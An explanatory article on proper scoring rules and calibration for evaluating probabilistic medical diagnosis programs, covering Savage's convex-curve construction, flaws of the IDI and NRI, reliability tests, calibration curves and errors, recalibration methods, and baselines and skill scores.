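Changing a proper score usually means that it no longer rewards honest probabilities. For example, the short version of the modified logarithmic score uses only the probability p given to the actual disease, and equals ln w(p), where w(p) = (1 − e)p + e. If e = 0.01 and a doctor believes that two possible diseases have probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%, reporting those probabilities gives an expected score of −0.0260, but rounding them to 100% and 0% gives a better one, −0.0230.

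The full formula, as reconstructed from its published values, also gives each absent disease a weight of e. Before anyone knows the diagnosis, the expected weight on disease j is (1 − e)qⱼ + e, which is w(qⱼ). The part of the expected score that depends on what the doctor states is therefore

Σ w(qⱼ) ln w(pⱼ)

This is the ordinary logarithmic score with w(q) and w(p) in place of q and p. The w values have the same total for any set of probabilities, so dividing by that total turns them into probabilities. The ordinary score is strictly proper, so the expectation is highest when w(p) = w(q), which happens only when p = q. For the doctor above, the honest probability now scores −0.0217 and the rounded one scores −0.0228.

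### Every proper score comes from a convex curve

In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that these scores belong to one very large family. A graph for the case of two diseases shows why. The horizontal axis is the true probability q of one disease, and the vertical axis is the expected score, with a minus sign on the quadratic score so that higher is better. For any fixed statement, the expected score is q times the score if that disease is present plus (1 − q) times the score if it is absent, so its graph is a straight line. The line for the statement "70%" runs from −0.98 at q = 0 to −0.18 at q = 1.

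The same graph can also show a curve of the score an honest person expects at each q. For the quadratic score this is −2q(1 − q), which falls from 0 at both ends to −0.5 in the middle. If the score is proper, no line can rise above this curve, because anyone whose belief lay where it did would expect a higher score by lying. Each line meets the curve at the q where its statement is the honest one. A curve that has such a line touching it from below at every point is *convex*, meaning it never bends downwards.

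The construction also works in reverse. Choose any convex curve G, draw the tangent at p, and read off its height at the two ends:

score if the disease is present = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

score if the disease is absent = G(p) − pG′(p)

where G′(p) is the slope. For G(p) = −2p(1 − p), the height at 0.7 is −0.42 and the slope is 0.8, which gives −0.18 and −0.98 again. Starting from p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the logarithmic score. The non-error rate comes from a V-shaped curve, and all statements above 50% share the right-hand side of the V as their tangent. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary that reprints much of the last part of Savage's paper, includes his remark that flat places in the curve make a score only weakly proper.

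The average probability fails this test because its lines cut through the curve. At q = 0.7, an honest person expects q² + (1 − q)² = 0.58, but the line for "100%" is at 0.70, so reporting certainty has the higher expected score. Keeping the curve and replacing the lines with its tangents gives twice the probability assigned to the actual disease minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals 1 minus the quadratic score. Subtracting the squared probabilities penalizes definite answers, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

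With three diseases, the curve becomes a bowl over a triangle, and planes replace the lines. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general description, in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete one. Gneiting and Raftery also proved a rigorous version of Savage's result for any finite list of outcomes.

### Programs have no motive to exaggerate

Rewarding honesty may seem irrelevant for a computer program, which has no beliefs to hide and does not care about its score. For a program, the "true" probability is the share of patients with the same findings who have the disease, and nobody suspects it of knowing that share and reporting a different one.

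But the developers use the score to choose between versions of a program. A developer can make any program's probabilities more extreme by raising them to a power above 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1. Squaring 70% and 30% gives 84% and 16%, and for patients of whom 70% have the first disease, the average probability for the actual disease rises from 0.58 to 0.64. The fifth power raises it to 0.69. A developer who tuned the power by this score would keep increasing it, even with no dishonest intention, until the program's probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%. With a strictly proper score and enough patients, the tuning would stop at a power of 1.

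Someone who only compares finished programs faces the same problem. Independence Bayes tends to make high probabilities too high, and the average-probability score rewards this fault. The 84.7% that the Leeds computer gave to the eventual diagnosis could reflect good information, overstatement or both.

Researchers often want to know whether adding a new blood test improves a program that predicts disease. One popular measure starts from the difference between the average probability given to patients who have the disease and the average given to patients who do not. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* defines the *integrated discrimination improvement*, or IDI, as the change in this difference from one model to another. The IDI is closely related to the average-probability score and has the same weakness. Imagine 100 patients with a true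 risk of 70% and 100 with a true risk of 30%. An honest program gives an average probability of 0.58 to those who have the disease and 0.42 to the rest, a difference of 0.16. If the program instead states 100% for the first group and 0% for the second, the difference grows to 0.40. The IDI is then 0.24, even though the program has no new information about the patients.

Jørgen Hilden, of the 1978 papers, returned to the subject with Thomas Gerds in *A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers* (2014). They showed with simulations and real cancer data that poorly calibrated models, whose probabilities do not match the observed frequencies, can look better on the IDI and on the *net reclassification index* (NRI), which counts how many patients move to a higher or lower risk category. In one simulation, such models appeared to improve on the model that had generated the data, which is the best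 model possible. Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found that the NRI is likely to be positive on a large, separate set of test patients even when the new test carries no information. The NRI came into very wide use soon after it appeared in 2008, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* recounts, though presumably few of its users meant to exaggerate anything.

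With language models, the tuning is automatic. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to answer questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is the non-error rate used as a training target, and it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. On the type of question used in training, the model got 63.0% right, but the typical gap between its stated confidence and its success rate was 37 percentage points. When they subtracted a quadratic penalty from the reward, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62.1%, and the gap fell to 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before this training, 46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 21 after training with the combined reward.

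Even under a proper score, a developer who cares more about coming first than about the expected score may gain by misstating probabilities. If two programs assess a single patient with a true probability of 70%, the one that states 75% will beat one that honestly states 70%, 70% of the time. Over a few thousand such patients, the honest program would almost certainly win, so this mainly matters in small contests. Rescaling a proper score can also make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which set a reference forecast at 0 and a perfect one at 1, are generally improper, although for the Brier version the gain from misstating probabilities becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

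A more serious difficulty for medicine is that the proofs assume someone will learn the actual disease whatever probability the doctor states. In a passage that Sono reprints, Savage points out that this assumption fails when the opinion decides what happens next, and gives surgery as an example. If doctors send a patient home because they think appendicitis is unlikely, and then record "non-specific pain", the low probability will seem to have been right. The Leeds team avoided this problem by keeping the computer's output from the clinicians. A hospital that acts on a program's advice cannot do that, and changing the scoring rule will not solve the problem.

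### Which proper score to use

Since every strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper score, there are infinitely many to choose from. They all put the true probabilities first, but they can disagree about which wrong probabilities are worse. Hoessly discusses a patient whose true risk of an event is 10%, and compares a model that states 0% with one that states 25%. The expected scores, with 1% and the correct answer added, are:

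| Stated risk | Quadratic score, two-outcome form (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0.0900 | −0.325 |
| 1% | 0.0981 | −0.470 |
| 0% | 0.1000 | −∞ |
| 25% | 0.1125 | −0.398 |

Of the four statements, 25% is the worst on the quadratic score but the best of the three wrong ones on the logarithmic score. Scoring more patients would not remove this disagreement, because the scores compared are already expected values.

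Savage thought the question of which proper score is best had proved "surprisingly unproductive". An ideal respondent gives the same answer under every proper score, so any reason to prefer one must come from how real respondents fall short of the ideal. Forty years later, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) still found no clear criterion for choosing. The choice matters for diagnostic programs, however, because they normally fall short and the score determines which shortcomings count most.

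The logarithmic score gives far more weight than the quadratic score to accuracy near 0% and 100%. Under the quadratic score, stating 51% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.0002 to the expected penalty, and so does stating 2% when the true probability is 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error also adds 0.0002, but the second adds 0.0031, about 16 times as much. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic score suits someone who wants precision at the extremes, while the quadratic score suits someone who wants equal precision across the whole range, such as a campaign looking for close races. Doctors who are ruling out a dangerous disease need precision at the low end.

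Because the logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes so severely, one or two patients can decide a small study's result. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), which looks for scores to use in training people, counts the infinite penalty for a confident mistake as a drawback. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the logarithmic and Brier scores for rare events and suggests that the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. That is seldom the case when a program is ruling out diseases.

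The unlimited penalty causes a different problem when developers combine the score with a reward of 1 for correct answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and states 30% confidence, its expected reward with the logarithmic score is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. It would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns exactly 0. With the two-outcome quadratic penalty, the honest answer earns 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which is more than 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the quadratic combination always favours the answer most likely to be right, and that the logarithmic one does not. The logarithmic score is still strictly proper by itself, so this is a reason to avoid it in a training reward but not in grading a finished program.

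The other dispute is whether a score should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the true answer. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that it should be when the score is used to judge a scientist's final conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give some credit for a near miss. Savage also thought that some wrong answers deserve lighter penalties than others. This seems right in medicine, since mistaking reflux for muscular pain is a smaller error than mistaking reflux for a clot in the lung.

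However, the objection is a reason to use a score that takes account of which diseases resemble each other or need the same treatment, rather than the quadratic score, which treats those two mistakes alike. Such a score is easy to build, because the sum of two proper scores is also proper, so honest probabilities would still have the best expected score. For example, one could add to the quadratic score a second one for the question "does this patient have a dangerous condition?" If a patient with reflux had been given a 48% probability of muscular pain, the extra penalty would be zero. If the 48% had gone to a clot instead, the extra penalty would be 0.48² = 0.23 in the two-outcome form.

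The logarithmic score is in principle the better choice for grading a finished program on a list that includes rare and dangerous diseases, provided the study is large enough that one patient can't decide the result. The quadratic score is safer for small studies and for training. Researchers should name their score before they see the results, because a developer could otherwise search the many proper scores for one that puts a favoured program first. If the logarithmic and quadratic scores disagree, it is worth reading the records of the patients whose actual disease received almost no probability, since a handful of them often cause the disagreement.

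## Reliability: testing whether 90% means 90%

A proper score reduces a program's performance to one number. That number can be poor because the patients' symptoms don't carry enough information to tell their diseases apart, or because the program turns good information into misleading probabilities. Knowing the cause matters because a simple correction can sometimes fix misleading probabilities, but missing information calls for better tests.

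The second paper of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* calls probabilities *reliable* if a disease "claimed to be 90% certain" occurs nine times out of ten on average, neither more nor less. Most researchers now call this property calibration. It is separate from *sharpness*, which is how close the stated probabilities come to 0 and 1, whether or not they are right. It is also separate from *discriminatory ability*, which is how well the probabilities agree with the diseases patients turn out to have. Three invented programs show the difference. Each assesses the same 100 patients, of whom 50 have appendicitis and 50 have non-specific pain:

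| Program | Stated probabilities | Leading disease correct | Reliable | Sharp | Discriminates | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% for each disease, every time | 50 of 100, by guessing | Yes | No | No | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 95% for one disease, 5% for the other | 50 of 100 | No | Yes | No | 0.905 |
| Good | 95% for one disease, 5% for the other | 95 of 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.095 |

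The vague program is perfectly reliable but useless. The overconfident program and the good one give the same probabilities, so they are equally sharp, and a surgeon can tell which to trust only by comparing those probabilities with the patients' actual diseases.

To test reliability directly, one would collect many patients with exactly the same findings and count how many have each disease. Ohmann and colleagues point out that there are usually too few such patients. The 1978 method avoids this problem by pooling all patients, whatever their findings.

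### The expected-score test

If every stated probability is true, we can calculate the expected average of each measure from the probabilities, without knowing the actual diagnoses. For example, the program gave the woman a 72% probability of appendicitis, 24% of non-specific pain and 4% of cholecystitis, so her leading diagnosis has a 72% chance of being correct. The expected non-error rate for a group of patients is therefore the mean of their largest probabilities.

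On the average probability given to the actual disease, the program has a 72% chance of scoring 0.72, a 24% chance of scoring 0.24, and a 4% chance of scoring 0.04. Its expected score is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04² = 0.578. The quadratic score is 1, minus twice the probability of the actual disease, plus the same sum of squares, so its expected value is 1 − 2 × 0.578 + 0.578 = 0.422, or 1 minus the sum of squares.

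The test compares these expected values with what happened. Suppose every patient has either appendicitis or non-specific pain. A program gives appendicitis a probability of 0.9 in 50 patients, 35 of whom have it, and 0.1 in another 50, 10 of whom have it.

1. The largest probability is always 0.9, so the expected non-error rate is 0.90. The sum of squares is always 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which is the expected average probability. The expected quadratic score is 0.18.
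2. The leading disease was correct in 35 + 40 = 75 patients, so the observed non-error rate is 0.75. The observed average probability is (75 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.70, and the observed quadratic score is 1 − 1.40 + 0.82 = 0.42.
3. The gaps, observed minus expected, are −0.15 for the non-error rate, −0.12 for the average probability and +0.24 for the quadratic score.
4. Chance alone would produce some gap. For one patient whose largest probability is m, the variance of the non-error count is m(1 − m), here 0.09. The variance of the probability given to the actual disease is Σp³ − (Σp²)², here 0.73 − 0.6724 = 0.0576. Adding these up over all patients, dividing by the square of the number of patients and taking the square root gives standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.024.
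5. Each gap divided by its standard deviation is −5.0. Reliable probabilities would give a ratio beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so this program's probabilities are not reliable.

The quadratic score adds no further test, because its gap is always −2 times the gap in the average probability and its standard deviation is twice as large. The ratio of gap to standard deviation therefore has the same size and the opposite sign.

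The statistician David Spiegelhalter published a test for yes-or-no predictions in 1986 that many researchers still use. The manual for the *brier* command in the statistics package Stata gives the formulas. If f is the stated probability, the two-outcome quadratic score should average f(1 − f), and its variance for one patient is f(1 − f)(1 − 2f)². For the 100 patients, the expected score is 0.09, the observed score is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.024, so the difference is +5.0 standard deviations. With two diseases, this test and the 1978 test on the average probability are algebraically identical apart from the sign.

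Both tests can pass a program whose probabilities are wrong. In the formula in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, each patient's gap is the outcome minus f, multiplied by (1 − 2f). That factor is zero when f is 50%, so a program that says 50% for everyone passes even if nine patients in ten have appendicitis. Gaps can also cancel when a program is overconfident about some patients and too cautious about others. Passing means even less when the sample is small. In Stata's example, a pundit gave a basketball team an average 48% chance of winning over 20 games. The team won 65% of them, but the ratio is only −0.63, so the pundit passes.

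Stata's p-value counts only scores that are worse than expected, so it detects overconfidence but misses excessive caution. The probabilities must be fixed before the test patients arrive. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) requires this for its own tests of fit, because their reference distribution assumes that nothing was estimated from the test data.

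### Overconfidence and size bias

A negative gap in the average probability is a sign of *overconfidence*, meaning that a program gives likely diseases too much probability and unlikely ones too little. Hilden illustrated this with a program that is 100% certain a patient has pneumonia, which adds 1 to the expected total. If the patient has pneumonia, the observed total also rises by 1 and the gap does not change. If not, the observed total stays the same and the gap falls by 1. A positive gap shows the opposite fault, underconfidence.

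*Size bias* is a tendency to give common diseases too much probability. To test for it, one adds up all the patients' probabilities for a disease and compares the total with the number who had it. For the program with 100 patients, the probabilities of appendicitis add up to 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 50 cases, and there were 45. The variance is p(1 − p) = 0.09 for each patient, so the standard deviation of the total is 3, and the difference divided by the standard deviation is (45 − 50)/3 = −1.67. A difference of five cases could easily be chance, although the program's overconfidence is beyond doubt.

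The 1978 paper cites a manuscript in which Hilden describes size bias as a distortion caused by small samples. One possible cause is that independence Bayes gives a disease a false probability of zero when the patient has a symptom that happens to be missing from all the records of that disease. A hospital with 20 records of a rare disease and 500 of a common one will get such zeros almost only for the rare disease, and the probability will go to the common one instead.

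Double counting related symptoms makes independence Bayes overconfident. Suppose appendicitis and non-specific pain are equally likely, and that 75% of patients with appendicitis lose their appetite, compared with 50% of those with non-specific pain. Loss of appetite then makes appendicitis 1.5 times as likely as non-specific pain, a probability of 60%. If nausea always accompanies loss of appetite, finding nausea as well should not change that probability, but independence Bayes multiplies the odds by 1.5 again and arrives at 69%. Four such symptoms would bring it to 84%. Absent symptoms have the same effect in the other direction, so the probabilities drift towards 0 and 1 as the program uses more related findings.

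Yu, Haug and colleagues (1988), in *Clustered knowledge representation*, found this in Iliad, a program for teaching medical students. They ran it on 517 patients who had a chest X-ray at a hospital in Salt Lake City, and treated each of four lung diseases as a separate yes-or-no question. They took the frequency of every finding from the same patients, so wrong frequencies could not explain a failure. Iliad was overconfident about all four diseases. The ratios for the average probability were −2.2 for asthma, −2.5 for pneumonia, −2.5 for a clot in the lung and −10.6 for chronic bronchitis.

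They then combined related findings into clusters. Several questions about coughing, for instance, produced a single result such as "confirmed", "suggested" or "denied". This fixed pneumonia and clots, but bronchitis still failed at −2.7 and asthma got slightly worse. Yu and colleagues found that "cough" was in two bronchitis clusters, so Iliad counted it twice. In asthma, a faulty rule could never return "denied", so Iliad treated every patient as having at least suspected airway obstruction. After repairs, all four ratios were within 1.96 of zero. The test had revealed errors that nobody suspected, although Yu and colleagues should have tested the repaired versions on new patients.

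### Splitting the quadratic score

The expected-score test shows whether probabilities are unreliable, but not how much of a poor score is due to that. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out a way to separate the parts in 1973. Put patients who received the same probability f into one group, let d be the share of the group with the disease, and let D be the share among all patients. The two-outcome quadratic score is then

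reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where reliability is the average of (f − d)² over all patients, resolution is the average of (d − D)², and uncertainty is D(1 − D). In the group of 100, 45% of patients have appendicitis. The parts are:

- Reliability: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.025
- Resolution: 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.45)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625
- Uncertainty: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

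The score is 0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.21, as before. The reliability term is a penalty, despite its name, so 0 is best. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the disease differs between groups. It reflects discriminatory ability, so larger values are better. According to Stata's manual, groups with frequencies of 40% and 60% have a resolution of 0.01, and groups with 30% and 70% have 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the patients, so it would be the same for any program.

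The reliability term of 0.025 is much smaller than the 0.12 gap between the observed score of 0.21 and the expected score of 0.09. If the program had stated 70% and 20%, the true frequencies in the two groups, it would have scored 0.185. It could have reached 0.09 only if the findings had really separated the patients into groups with 90% and 10% appendicitis. So most of the gap comes from information the program did not have, and adjusting its probabilities cannot supply that information.

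The decomposition is exact only if everyone in a group received the same probability. Stata's example divides the pundit's 20 forecasts into five groups with similar probabilities, and the three parts come to 0.0461 − 0.0875 + 0.2275 = 0.1861, but the actual score is 0.1828. The difference is small here, but the parts depend on how the analyst forms the groups.

### Calibration curves

A *calibration curve* plots the observed frequency of a disease against its stated probability. Reliable probabilities lie along the diagonal. The 100 patients give two points. The point on the right is below the diagonal, with a stated probability of 90% and an observed frequency of 70%. The point on the left is above it, with a stated probability of 10% and an observed frequency of 20%. Overconfident programs typically show this pattern.

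Researchers often summarise the curve by converting both probabilities to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitting a straight line. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) explains how to read the result. A *calibration slope* below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. The *calibration intercept*, fitted with the slope held at 1, is positive if the probabilities are too low overall. For the 100 patients, the slope is 0.51 and the intercept is −0.54.

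Few programs give 50 patients the same probability, so the analyst usually has to group patients with similar probabilities. The breast cancer study tested its program for predicting whether drug treatment before surgery will clear the tumour. It divided 1,412 patients into four groups of equal size and plotted each group as a point. With more groups, each point is less certain because it represents fewer patients. If 35 of 50 patients in a group have the disease, a 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 56% to 81%, but if 7 of 10 have it, the interval runs from 40% to 89%.

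Using fewer groups can hide errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a group can conceal each other. Suppose half the patients in a group were given a probability of 82% and 92% of them had the disease, while the other half were given 98% and 88% of them had it. The average stated probability and the average frequency are both 90%, so the group's point lies on the diagonal, even though the stated probability was 10 percentage points too low for the first half and 10 points too high for the second.

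A smooth curve avoids fixed groups, but it still pools patients with similar probabilities, and someone must choose how wide a range to pool. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can estimate the squared size of the error consistently without assumptions. When each patient has a different probability, each probability has only one observed outcome, so any estimate has to assume that patients with nearly equal probabilities have nearly equal risks.

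Even a perfect curve would leave room for error. If a program says 50% for everyone, and the disease is present in 30% of the men and 70% of the women, the curve is perfect but the number is wrong for every patient. Researchers therefore distinguish several levels of calibration. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* gives them thresholds in simulations where the true risks are known:

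| Level | What the study requires, in addition to the level above |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average stated risk within 1 percentage point of the true average |
| Weak | Slope within 0.1 of 1, intercept within 0.1 of 0 |
| Moderate | Average error along the calibration curve of at most 1.5 points |
| Strong (approximately) | Error of at most 3 points for 90% of patients |

The study uses tighter thresholds, in percentage points, for rare outcomes, because an error of 1 point is large when the average risk is 3%. Strong calibration means that the probability is right for every combination of findings. Ohmann and colleagues started from this ideal, but real patient records can seldom show that it has been met.

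### The expected calibration error and its weaknesses

The most common single measure of unreliability is the *expected calibration error*, the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of patients in each group. For the 100 patients it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Damani and colleagues' gap of 37 percentage points for a language model was a figure of this kind. Clinical researchers usually use a version called the *integrated calibration index*, which averages the distance along a smooth curve.

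Calibration error is easy to grasp, but it is a bad target. A program that gave all 100 patients a 45% probability of appendicitis would have a calibration error of zero, but its quadratic score of 0.2475 would be worse than the overconfident program's 0.21. This happens with real data too. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 prediction methods, one of which gives everyone the overall frequency of the outcome as their probability. That method ranked first on an index based on calibration error, but on the logarithmic score it tended to beat only the three worst methods.

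Chance also inflates the calibration error, because the observed frequency in a group usually differs from the true probability, and the calculation counts differences in either direction as error. Even if the probabilities of 90% and 10% had been perfectly reliable, the 100 patients would have shown an average calibration error of about 0.033 in two groups of 50 and about 0.070 in ten groups of 10.

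*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calculates the size of this bias for smooth curves. Where the true error is zero, the estimated error averages about 0.8 standard errors. On the paper's illustrative curve, a true error of 1.0 percentage point gives an average estimate of 2.5 points, while a true error of 4.5 points gives 4.7. The bias is therefore worst for well-calibrated programs and small samples. The paper demonstrates this by testing the same models on the records of 500 and of 32,000 heart attack patients. The larger sample is 64 times the size, so its standard errors should be roughly an eighth as large, and so should the spurious error of a perfectly calibrated program.

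This matters when a hospital checks whether a program works equally well for different groups of patients. The program's probabilities will seem worse for a minority with few records, even if there is no real difference. Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer several corrections. The one that removed the most bias in their simulations shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor. That factor is chosen so that the shrunken errors plus chance would produce the observed average error. When there was little bias to remove, this correction sometimes made the estimates slightly less accurate.

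An overall figure can also hide where the errors are. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that classify patients' conditions and found a much higher calibration error for the positive class (condition present) than for the negative one. Changing the number of groups did not remove the difference. When a disease is rare, patients without it dominate the average, so the overall error can be low even if the error for patients who have the disease is high.

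### More than two diseases

When there are more than two possible diseases, many evaluators check only the one rated most probable. Suppose a program gives each of 200 patients a 70% probability of appendicitis, 25% of non-specific pain and 5% of cholecystitis, but 70% have appendicitis, 5% have non-specific pain and 25% have cholecystitis. The leading diagnosis is correct as often as predicted, so the program passes the non-error test, even though cholecystitis is five times as common as predicted.

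The test on the average probability does detect the fault. The expected average is 0.555, the observed average is 0.515, and the ratio with 200 patients is −2.5. The test uses all the probabilities and needs no groups, so it works for any number of diseases. However, it does not identify which disease's probabilities are at fault. To find that out, Ohmann and colleagues divided the probabilities for each disease into four intervals and compared the expected and observed number of cases in each.

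The strictest requirement is that the whole set of probabilities should be right. Among patients given probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% for three diseases, the diseases should occur in those proportions. Testing this by grouping patients who received the same set soon becomes impossible as the number of diseases grows. Even if a program rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible sets for three diseases and 8,008 for seven.

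*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the groups with a second model, fitted to predict how often each disease occurs given the program's stated probabilities. To estimate the average absolute error, the second model only has to identify whether each stated probability is too high or too low. The size of the error can then be calculated from the outcomes. Misjudging the direction matters little where the stated probability is nearly correct, because each mistake counts in proportion to the error at that point.

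### Recalibration and what it cannot fix

Probabilities that are unreliable in a consistent way can be corrected. Replacing 90% with 70% and 10% with 20% in the earlier program improves its two-outcome quadratic score from 0.21 to 0.185. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, compared three general methods, all of which assume that a higher score means a higher risk. One is Platt's method, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Another, a semi-parametric method, assumes that the scale can be stretched so that the scores of patients with and without the disease follow two bell-shaped distributions.

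Isotonic regression, the third method, assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts patients by score and assigns each a 1 if they have the disease and a 0 if they do not. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The zeros and ones at the ends are a problem because the logarithmic score becomes infinite if even one later patient given a 0 has the disease, or one given a 1 does not.

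None of these methods reverses the ranking of any two patients, so they leave discrimination essentially unchanged. Chen and colleagues use this to refute an influential claim that a model can improve its calibration only by giving up discrimination. The claim rested on a proof that no perfectly calibrated model can have an AUROC above 0.83, but the proof assumes that patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most probabilities are near 0 or 1, a perfectly calibrated model can have an AUROC close to 1.

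Recalibration may improve or worsen the probabilities of a program that is already good. Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five recalibration methods on 21 prediction models. Venn–Abers was the best, improving the logarithmic score by 14% on average, and beta calibration improved it by almost as much. Platt's method helped in only about half the cases. Isotonic regression improved the average quadratic score but slightly worsened the logarithmic one, probably because it can produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Several of the strongest models usually did better without any correction. This may be partly because the developer must set aside some patients to fit the correction, which leaves the program fewer to learn from.

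A correction fitted to one group of patients may also not work for another. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (2019) recommends using large samples to check calibration in new settings, and updating the model where necessary.

Calibration and discrimination need not conflict in theory, but developers may not always achieve both in practice. Li and Haug (1993), in *Evaluating the quality of a probabilistic diagnostic system using different inferencing strategies*, tested a program for diagnosing kidney masses on 72 patients. They calculated the probabilities in three ways: a multi-membership Bayesian method, minimal diagnosis, and a Bayesian network, which can represent links between findings. They found trade-offs among accuracy, reliability and discriminating power. With 72 patients, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the study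 is stronger evidence that these trade-offs occur than that any one method is best.

Iliad's results show a conflict of this kind in more detail. Yu and colleagues did not report quadratic scores, but one can calculate them from the observed and expected average probabilities:

| Disease | Non-error rate, before and after clustering | Quadratic score, before and after clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 93.2% → 88.2% | 0.100 → 0.175 |
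| Chronic bronchitis | 90.1% → 94.2% | 0.172 → 0.090 |
| Clot in the lung | 96.7% → 95.4% | 0.042 → 0.068 |
| Asthma | 96.5% → 91.9% | 0.071 → 0.118 |

Clustering made all four sets of probabilities pass the reliability test, but it worsened both the non-error rate and the quadratic score for three of the diseases. The overconfident version was clearly better at diagnosing pneumonia. Clustering had presumably removed useful detail along with the repetition, and recalibrating the original probabilities might have corrected the overconfidence without that loss. Still, Iliad was a teaching program, and Yu and colleagues valued clusters partly because they gave students more realistic explanations. Li and Haug concluded that a system's purpose should determine which aspect of its performance matters most.

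## Reading a score: baselines, rare diseases and chance

Before Yu and colleagues clustered its findings, Iliad had a quadratic score of 0.042 for clots in the lung and 0.100 for pneumonia. Lower scores are better, but Iliad was not necessarily better at diagnosing clots. If clots were the rarer disease among the 517 patients, any program could have scored well on them by giving everyone a low probability.

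A score of 0.2 is just as hard to interpret unless one knows what a program could score without examining any patients. In the two-outcome form, 0.2 is a modest success if half the patients have the disease, since stating 50% for everyone scores 0.25. If 20% have the disease, declaring everyone healthy also scores 0.2, and stating 20% for everyone scores 0.16, which is better. A well-calibrated model in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* scores 0.139 at the same prevalence.

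### Two baselines

The *indifferent system* gives every disease the same probability for every patient. With m diseases, that probability is 1/m, so its full quadratic score is

1 − 2 × (1/m) + m × (1/m)² = 1 − 1/m

An indifferent system, which gives each of m diseases the same probability, has a Brier score of 1 − 1/m. This is 0.5 for two diseases, 0.667 for three and 0.857 for seven. Its logarithmic score is −ln m. Neither score depends on which diseases the patients turn out to have, so chance doesn't affect them. Anyone who has worked in an emergency department could easily beat this system, because they know that some diseases are much more common than others.

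A stricter baseline gives every patient the same probabilities, equal to the disease frequencies. If a share fⱼ of patients has disease j, the average probability given to the actual disease is Σfⱼ², and the average quadratic score is 1 − 2Σfⱼ² + Σfⱼ² = 1 − Σfⱼ². With 30% appendicitis, 60% non-specific pain and 10% cholecystitis, the score is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, compared with 0.667 for the indifferent system. For a yes-or-no question in the two-outcome form, the formula becomes f(1 − f). No other fixed set of probabilities scores better on the same patients, so a program that scores above 0.54 here has done worse than someone who knew only the disease frequencies.

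### Skill scores

A *skill score* expresses the improvement over a baseline:

skill = 1 − (program's score / baseline's score)

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes the skill score as a forecast's improvement over the baseline, as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. The result therefore depends on the baseline. With the three diseases above, a program that scores 0.50 has a skill of 25% against the indifferent system, but only 7% against the disease frequencies.

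Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The index of prediction accuracy*, recommend the version with the frequency baseline for medicine. They illustrate it with 217 men whose doctors were monitoring a prostate cancer instead of treating it. They built models on 137 of the men and tested them on the other 80:

| Prediction | Model's score | Baseline's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer progresses within 1 year | 0.162 | 0.174 | 7.3% |
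| Cancer progresses or the patient dies within 3 years | 0.214 | 0.236 | 9.2% |
| Cancer progresses within 4 years | 0.204 | 0.250 | 18.3% |

The one-year predictions have the best score and the least skill. Few cancers had progressed by then, so even the baseline did well.

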